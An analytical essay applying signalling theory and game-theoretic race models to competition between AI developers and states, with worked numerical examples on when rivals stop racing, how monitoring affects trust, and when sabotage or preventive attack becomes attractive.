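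Installment costs were the least effective signals. The difference between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 was small enough to be due to chance, which Quek thinks is because people discount future payments. Drawing on psychological research, he also suggests that people think about distant events abstractly and optimistically. This may make senders too confident that others believe them, and receivers too confident in their original beliefs. If so, a developer with twenty-year contracts may greatly overestimate how much those contracts have convinced its rivals of its resolve.

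All these respondents knew exactly what the signal had cost. Real receivers have to infer the cost, and they may trust what they discover themselves more than what the sender tells them. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy's televised announcement of a naval blockade did not immediately convince the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back down. Shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement, Khrushchev received reports that American forces had moved to a higher state of alert and that hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. He also learned that an American journalist had told Soviet agents an attack was close. Quek treats the order to the hospitals as a reducible cost. The order also had few innocent explanations, and the Soviets had discovered it through their own intelligence service.

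An AI developer's rivals might learn more from its electricity contracts, or from its suppliers and former staff, than from its announcements. A developer that wanted to be believed would then have to make sure that all these sources were consistent.

### How rarely states tie their hands

Reiter thinks that much of what looks like hand-tying between states is not. The American troops in West Berlin during the Cold War, for example, could not have stopped a Soviet attack. Schelling saw them as a tripwire, because their deaths would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. But Reiter concludes from the archives that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe for this purpose. He also doubts that adversaries would often believe that a few deaths could trigger a war of revenge.

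NATO's leaders describe their deployments as signals. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the alliance had about 40,000 troops under its command in eastern Europe, and Stoltenberg said they were there to send Moscow "a very clear message". But a force of that size can also fight, and his statement is evidence only of what NATO wanted Russia to think, not of what Russia thought.

Alliance treaties also bind their members less than they appear to. Reiter finds that every alliance formed since 1945 contains language that lets its members decide whether a particular war obliges them to act. He finds no clear violation of any of these treaties once he allows for that language. A record of keeping promises is therefore weak evidence of commitment if the promises always allowed exceptions. This also applies to an AI developer that has never broken its own safety policy but wrote the policy's exceptions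 itself.

A state could give up its discretion over a threat by letting a machine carry it out. Sawada and colleagues cite Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) for evidence that people perceive automated systems as commitment devices. Reiter, however, maintains that no state has tried to make its threats credible by giving computers the power to start a war, and he says this is true even of the Soviet Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine. These findings are compatible, because the first is about how people perceive such systems and the second is about what governments have been willing to build. Leaders may avoid automation because it would bind them.

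Reiter also expects states to prefer sunk costs to tied hands, although Fearon's model shows that tied hands give a better result on average. In Fearon's model, a leader knows what the prize is worth to him when he chooses his signal. Reiter's leaders expect circumstances to change, so they prefer to spend money in advance, which leaves them free to stay out of a war. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its next system will be can buy chips and still stop, whereas a heavy penalty for stopping might force it to continue after a frightening discovery.

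Reiter's claim is about usual practice, and he allows that leaders sometimes tie their hands, though no more tightly than they think necessary. He limits the claim to commitments to go to war, where a mistake could be catastrophic, and expects people to bind themselves more tightly where flexibility is worth less. A company that fears nothing worse than bankruptcy may therefore bind itself more tightly than one that thinks it could lose control of its own systems.

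### Reassuring a rival and coercing one

Most of this evidence concerns threats. A developer that wants its rival to give up tries to look as determined as possible, which resembles what Yoder calls coercive bargaining. If it instead wants the rival to relax, perhaps so that both can slow down, it tries to show that their goals are compatible. Yoder calls this reassurance and argues that it is generally harder than coercive bargaining.

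Shifts in power affect which signals are believed. A weak but rising state has good reason to cooperate, whatever it plans to do later, because hostile behaviour might provoke others to stop its rise. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China cooperated because it accepted the existing order or because it was waiting, so the United States hedged. A rising state's threats are easier to believe, because a state that is willing to fight while it is weak will be more willing once it is strong. By the same reasoning, a developer that is behind but catching up quickly should find it easier to convince others that it will stay in the race than that it will stop once it is ahead.

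Honest senders also sacrifice more to reassure a rival than to threaten one. A peaceful state that reduces its army to prove its intentions becomes more vulnerable to every other state, including those it wasn't trying to reassure. Similarly, if developer A stops training to reassure developer B, it also falls behind developer C. A may refuse to stop even if it sincerely wants a truce with B, and its refusal looks the same as that of a developer that never wanted one.

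Audience costs are less help here too. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for abandoning threats, or did not punish them at all. This supports Patell and Guest's doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Allies might object, but they can punish the sender only if they matter to it and have alternatives. Customers could perhaps punish a developer in the same way if competitors offer a similar model, provided the customers wanted the developer to keep its promise.

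It is also hard to work out what the sender cares about. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. Some of these matter far more to the United States than others, so China has an incentive to stress the less threatening ones whether or not they are its real motive. In a bargaining contest, though, both sides gain from being frank about their priorities. In the 1960s, the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more believable.

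Cheap talk can be credible when it includes a concession. For example, a developer could announce that it was leaving video generation to its rivals so that it could concentrate on its most capable models. This would strengthen its claim to care about the frontier, because a developer bluffing about its resolve in both areas would want to keep video generation.

Coercion usually needs some reassurance as well as a credible threat. As Schelling noted, "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes he won't be shot once he stops. A commitment to keep racing whatever happens contains no such promise. If B expects A to use its lead to destroy B's business or dominate B's country, B has little reason to drop out, even if it is certain that A will continue. A would have to convince B both that A will never leave the race and that B will be reasonably safe after losing, and evidence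 of A's resolve could easily make B doubt that it will be safe.

Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. The receiver can make it easier by taking some precautions whatever the sender does, because a hostile sender then gains less by pretending to be friendly. For example, B might keep a research team and a reserve of chips no matter how sincere A's promise to stop seemed. A would then gain less by deceiving B, so B could trust the promise slightly more.

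### Whose resolve is it?

When a developer and its rival are in different countries, the rival must also decide whether the developer acts for its government. Patell and Guest cite Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, which is direct evidence that some people make this connection. It doesn't show that China's leaders do, or that they would interpret a large chip order or an open release the same way. None of the experiments and crises described above involved AI, so applying them to officials in Beijing or Washington requires inference.

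A Chinese official who assumes that American companies are arms of the state could see a company's plan to build a data centre for cloud customers as a sign of national resolve. If the company later cancelled the project because the electricity supply was late, the official might see that as a national retreat.

If an American developer runs out of money, its government could rescue it, or its chips and researchers could move to an American competitor. One company's resolve is therefore a poor guide to whether the country will continue. A Chinese official who treats American developers as ordinary businesses might overlook this and expect the failing company to leave the race. American officials have the same problem with Chinese developers, since an open model release by a company such as Alibaba could be a way to sell cloud services, part of a national plan, or both.

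How much the two governments can learn from each other's signals also depends on what they already believe about each other. According to Yoder, China has moved from playing down its claims over Taiwan and the South China Sea to openly stressing its willingness to fight for them, as the belief has grown that its goals conflict with America's. If that belief extends to AI, each side would learn little from a further show of determination by the other, and would be very suspicious of an offer of restraint.

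### The conditions applied to AI

Of the signals that AI developers have used, a non-cancellable contract with public terms comes closest to meeting all six conditions. But unless the contracted capacity would be worth much less to the developer without further training, even this doesn't show that the developer will stay in the race.

| Condition | Spending on compute | Open release | Public vow to race |
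|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can observe it | Partly, since contract terms often stay private | Yes | Yes |
| Too expensive for an unresolved developer | Only if leaving costs a lot and the chips have little other use | Rarely, because a failing developer loses little by publishing | Only if somebody would punish a retreat |
| No ordinary motive explains it | Not while customers want more capacity | Seldom, as release can win users or hurt competitors | No, since it may please investors or voters |
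| No quiet reversal | Suppliers may agree privately to new terms | The weights stay public, but the next model can be closed | The speaker can reinterpret the words |
| Successors are bound | Yes, by contracts | Not to release or train another model | Hardly |
| Rivals have room to learn | Less, if they already expect everyone to build | Yes, but mostly about release policy | Little, after many similar vows |

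## What rivals do when they think a competitor will never stop

Suppose A's signals have convinced B that A will never leave the race. *Racing to Ruin*, the August 2026 model of firms that share a risk of disaster, covers almost exactly this situation because it allows for a type of firm that never stops.

### A danger that lasts until both firms stop

Two identical firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. It keeps selling what it has already built, but its profit shrinks as the other firm's technology improves. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on the more advanced technology, so a firm that stops makes itself no safer unless the other firm stops too.

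Each extra moment of development raises a firm's future profits by some percentage and adds some chance of losing them all. Even if its rival made no progress, the firm should stop once the yearly rate of disaster is higher than the rate at which progress raises its profits. The firm in the model cares only about profits, so if progress doubled them every year, it would accept up to a 50% chance of disaster each year.

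If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would no longer gain by continuing against a rival that has stopped. If firm A stops there, firm B will notice and stop too, so A can end the danger by stopping. The same reasoning works for more than two firms. The technology always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

Firms that stop in time to save their remaining profits may still stop too late to avoid disaster. Suppose progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, while disaster arrives at a rate that starts at 0.1 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. By the model's formula, both firms stop after about four years, by which time there is a 63% chance that the disaster has already happened.

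Competition for customers can make firms stop later. In one of the paper's examples, the firms would stop after about one year if technology had no effect on their market shares, but could continue for up to three and a half years if it had a moderate effect.

### Waiting for the other firm to stop

Now suppose that when A stops, B finds out only after a random delay. In the meantime B keeps developing, so A's profit shrinks and the danger continues. Each firm would rather stop second, after hearing that the other has stopped, so the race becomes a war of attrition.

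If news is slow enough, no firm gains by stopping first, so racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. If news is fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They overshoot somewhat, but when the average delay is short, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay. A firm can't gain much by outlasting a rival that will hear the news soon, and both lose by continuing.

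So far, each firm knows that the other would like to stop if it were sure its rival would stop too. In practice, a firm may doubt this, as with the conditional offers made at Davos. *Racing to Ruin* therefore adds a second type of firm that never stops. It calls the first type "rational" and the second "crazy", though a sane developer that has made it impossible for itself to stop would behave like the "crazy" type.

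### How much trust a firm needs before it stops

The model is easiest to work through when the danger stays constant and is already high enough that both firms would like to stop together. Measure time in years and let

- *r* = 0.1 be the rate at which firms discount future profits
- *λ* = 1 be the rate at which disaster arrives while anyone is racing, which means a 63% chance within a year
- *α* = 0.5 be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit
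- *β* = 0.45 be the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit
- *ω* = 0.5 be the rate at which news of a stop arrives, which means an average delay of two years.

These values and the results below are not in the paper, but the results follow from its formulas. The paper's own figures use *β* = 0.25, which violates its stated condition that *r* must exceed *α* − *β*.

A firm can then expect the following, in multiples of its current yearly profit:

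| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm races until it hears | (*r* + *ω*) / (*r*(*ω* + *r* + *λ* − *α*)) | 5.45 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival races until it hears | (*r* + *ω*) / (*r*(*ω* + *r* + *λ* + *β*)) | 2.93 |
| Both race forever | 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) | 0.95 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) | 0.65 |

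Suppose each firm expects the other to stop today if it is rational. A firm can stop too, or it can keep racing until it hears that its rival really has stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting for the news costs the firm 10 − 5.45 = 4.55. If the rival never stops, the firm gains 0.95 − 0.65, or about 0.31, by still being in the race. It therefore stops if the odds that its rival is rational are at least

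0.31 / 4.55 = 0.068,

which is a probability of about 6%.

A firm needs more trust in its rival to stop first. If a rational rival will stop only after it hears that the firm has stopped, stopping first raises the firm's payoff from 0.95 to 2.93, a gain of about 2. Against a rival that never stops, the firm still loses 0.31 by stopping first. For stopping first to be worthwhile, the odds that the rival is rational must now be at least 0.156, or a probability of about 13%.

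Below 6%, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. Between 6% and 13%, both rational firms stop if each expects a rational rival to stop today, and both race forever if each expects the other to do so.

If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational above 13%, both racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected this outcome would do better to stop and wait for its rival to follow. Rational firms might still fail to stop, but the probability of this is at most (0.156 / odds)², where the odds are those each firm gives to its rival being rational. If each thinks there is a 50% chance, the odds are 1 and the limit is about 2.4%. This limit applies only when both firms are in fact rational. If each has an independent 50% chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is, in which case the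 disaster happens anyway.

These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a small chance of ending it is worth taking. If *λ* is 0.6 instead of 1, the middle region disappears. Waiting for confirmation is then less risky, so a firm needs more trust to stop at the same time as its rival (32%) than to stop first (24%). Below 24%, every equilibrium is an endless race. Between 24% and 32%, rational firms can't all stop at an agreed moment, because each would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, but one can still stop first and the other follow.

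Doubt about the rival contributes more to endless racing here than slow news does. With the original values but no doubt, endless racing would be an equilibrium only if news took an average of 19 years or more to arrive.

### Why a convincing signal makes the rival race

If B is certain that A will never stop, B gets 0.95 by racing and 0.65 by stopping, so it races. B would lose ground to A by stopping and would still be exposed to the same disaster. In the game of chicken, by contrast, the same certainty makes B yield.

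B can decide not to stop first without being certain that A will never stop. Suppose B starts with a 20% belief that A is rational, or odds of 0.25. A then signs a contract that a never-stopping developer would always sign and a rational one would sign only one time in five. B's odds fall to 0.05, below the lower threshold. The paper's proof for that region uses only a firm's own belief about its rival, so whatever A is planning, B will not stop before it hears that A has stopped.

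A also loses by this. It would get 10 if both firms stopped, but gets 0.95 if both race forever. Even if B gave up, A would race on alone because it couldn't stop, and would expect only 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α*), or 1.67. At this level of danger, an irreversible commitment to keep racing is a bad idea even when it makes the rival quit.

The damage from a bluff is easier to undo than the damage from a binding commitment. If A only pretended that it would never stop, it can still stop first, and a rational B will stop too when it learns that A has. A no longer has this option if it has bound itself to continue.

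When the danger is low enough that *λ* is below *α*, both firms keep going whatever they believe about each other, so A's signal has no effect on B's decision. Investors and governments probably disagree about which case is more realistic. A yearly disaster rate of 1 is far above what most developers would admit to, but their profits after chip costs may also grow more slowly than the example assumes.

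### When faster news makes stopping harder

Inspections and better intelligence let a firm learn sooner that its rival has stopped, which has two opposite effects. It rewards a firm for stopping first, because its rival follows sooner. It also reduces what a firm loses by continuing to race until it has proof that its rival has stopped, which undermines a plan to stop together.

Suppose each firm believes there is about a 7% chance (odds of 0.08) that its rival is rational, and the other values stay the same.

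| Average delay before news arrives | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Two years | They may stop together, or they may race forever |
| One year | They race forever in every equilibrium |
| Six months | They race forever at most 60% of the time |

The first row gives way to the second at a delay of about 17 months, and the second to the third at about 10 months. A monitoring scheme that cut the delay from two years to one would therefore remove the only good outcome, while one that cut it below about 10 months would make it worthwhile for one firm to stop first. With more trust, this problem need not arise. At a 50% belief, endless racing is ruled out at all three speeds, and faster news lowers the upper limit on the chance that rational firms never stop.

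Monitoring also can't fully replace trust. Even with instant news, rational firms would race forever in every equilibrium if each believed there was less than about a 3.3% chance that the other was rational. B would learn at once if A stopped, but it would have no reason to expect A to stop. If a developer convinced its rivals that it would never stop, their monitoring would be nearly useless for ending the race.

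### Firms that can pause and restart

Developers can restart after pausing, as OpenAI did each time it paused in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh, who also wrote *Racing to Ruin*, present a second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In it, each of two firms chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the leading firm's technology is above the level that safety research has reached, so the danger continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

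In the model, firms can race or "pace", which means they avoid getting too far ahead of safety. The analysis mainly covers equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. Of this kind, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are at intermediate levels, and only pacing is at high levels. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing.

Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and *α* and *β* are again 0.5 and 0.45, so the profits of two firms racing side by side grow at a rate of only 0.05 a year. Suppose also that the danger is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety then do better by both pacing than by both racing if disaster arrives at a rate above 0.025 a year. This threshold is low because pacing gives up only half of a small gain.

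In this model, a firm can promise never to leave the race and still show restraint. Firm A may even need to be ready to race for a slowdown to hold, because the threat that both firms will race later can discourage either from breaking it now. A promise never to *pause*, however, would rule out pacing.

A committed laggard might also make the leader slow down for a while. If B is ahead, B alone sets the level of danger until A catches up, so B can reduce the danger by pausing even though it knows A is racing at full speed. This cannot happen in *Racing to Ruin* because both firms move at the same speed until one stops for good.

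Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm hides its latest systems until it deploys them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. OpenAI's three weeks of unannounced training in October were a brief example of such secrecy.

### More firms, and risk that each firm adds

If any single firm can keep the danger going, B has to consider whether all its rivals would stop, which becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. If B faces three rivals and thinks each has an independent 50% chance of being rational, the chance that all three are is 12.5%. That would be slightly too low for B to stop first if the threshold for one rival applied to the group, although *Racing to Ruin* doesn't calculate thresholds for more than two firms.

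*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. It also suggests that consolidation and commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments, so a commitment can help if it binds a firm to something other than racing.

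B's stopping might do more good if each active firm added to the risk, for instance because each could have its own accident. An appendix to *Racing to Ruin* covers this case, but only when firms observe each other perfectly and are certain of each other's type. It finds that no firm goes beyond the point where a lone firm would stop.

The payoffs from the worked example show what happens when B is sure that A will never stop. Let *λ*₁ be the rate of disaster with one active firm and *λ*₂ the rate with two. B gets 1/(*r* + *λ*₁ + *β*) by stopping and 1/(*r* + *λ*₂ − *α* + *β*) by racing, so it stops only if

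*λ*₂ − *λ*₁ > *α*.

With *α* = 0.5 and *λ*₁ = 1, B yields if the rate of disaster with two firms is above 1.5. In general, B yields only if its exit would lower the rate of disaster by more than the rate at which B's own progress would have raised its profits. That seems unlikely if most of the danger comes from whoever has the most capable system.

The danger might also continue after everyone stopped training, because a dangerous model could still be in use or in the hands of thieves. If the risk in the worked example stayed at its current level after both firms stopped, stopping would gain them nothing, and both would race no matter how much they trusted each other.

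### Sabotage and preventive attack

A government that believes a foreign developer will never stop might try to stop it by force. Fudenberg and Koh cite two works for the idea that a threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China: *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) and a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project.

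B's threat to wreck any data centre that continues the work requires little trust. B doesn't have to believe A's promise to stop, as long as A knows that B will carry out the threat. A's spending on large data centres, which convinced B of A's resolve, also gave B targets that are expensive and easy to spot.

Sabotage could also let B reach the outcome where both sides stop, which it can't reach by stopping alone. Suppose B is a state that values the outcomes in the worked example as the firms do. If B is certain that A will never stop, it gets 0.95 by racing. If sabotage would permanently stop A, B could stop too and get 10. Even with only a 50% chance of success, B would try sabotage if the attempt lowered its payoff by less than about 4.5. B would gain less from sabotage if A might stop anyway, so A's show of resolve makes sabotage more attractive.

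But the threat can deter A only while A can still stop. If A has already committed itself irrevocably, B must either carry out the threat or abandon it. Schelling's general burned his bridge to leave the enemy with the last clear chance to avoid a clash. B is in the enemy's position here, and it might attack instead.

Whether B would really attack is much less certain. A strike on another nuclear power's territory could lead to a war far worse than losing a technological race, and A knows that B knows this. A limited cyberattack is a more credible threat because it risks less, but it might delay A by only a few months, after which A would rebuild with better protection. If B hides its role to avoid retaliation, A may blame an accident and not learn that states that keep racing get attacked. In Root's model, sabotage is part of the competition and doesn't end it.

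B would start a preventive war only if it also thought that losing the race would be intolerable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. He thinks it would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, because both would be very complex, nobody could test them realistically, and the other side could use decoys or different ways of delivering its weapons. Even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages could not then safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If B's leaders agree, they can tolerate losing the race and have little reason to start a war over it.

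In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A state that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack first.

An invented example shows how this fear and A's commitment work together. Suppose B would lose 20 if A came to dominate it, and B thinks there is a 60% chance of this if A continues. An attack would have a 50% chance of preventing A's dominance, but it would also carry a 5% risk of a nuclear war in which B would lose 100, for an expected loss of 5.

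If B thinks A is as likely to stop as to continue, B's expected loss from domination is 6. An attack would reduce that loss by 3, which isn't worth the risk. Once A has convinced B that it will never stop, the expected loss doubles to 12 and an attack would reduce it by 6, so B attacks. But if B shared Fearon's view and put the chance of domination at 20%, an attack would reduce the expected loss by just 2 even after A's commitment, so B would not attack.

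A faster race could raise or lower the risk. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes developers cut corners, and he warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. A's commitment to keep racing removes some of B's doubt about A's intentions, but B still doesn't know how close A is to a system that B would fear.

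Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project. A state can make attacks less likely to succeed by hardening, hiding or duplicating its facilities. It can threaten retaliation, though this works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. It can also offer transparency or a share of the technology, so that its rival has more to lose by attacking.

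If A hides its data centres so that B can't destroy them, B will also find it harder to tell whether A has stopped using them. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, A has slowed the news of its own stop. Hiding the data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed, but A will also gain less if it ever decides to stop first.
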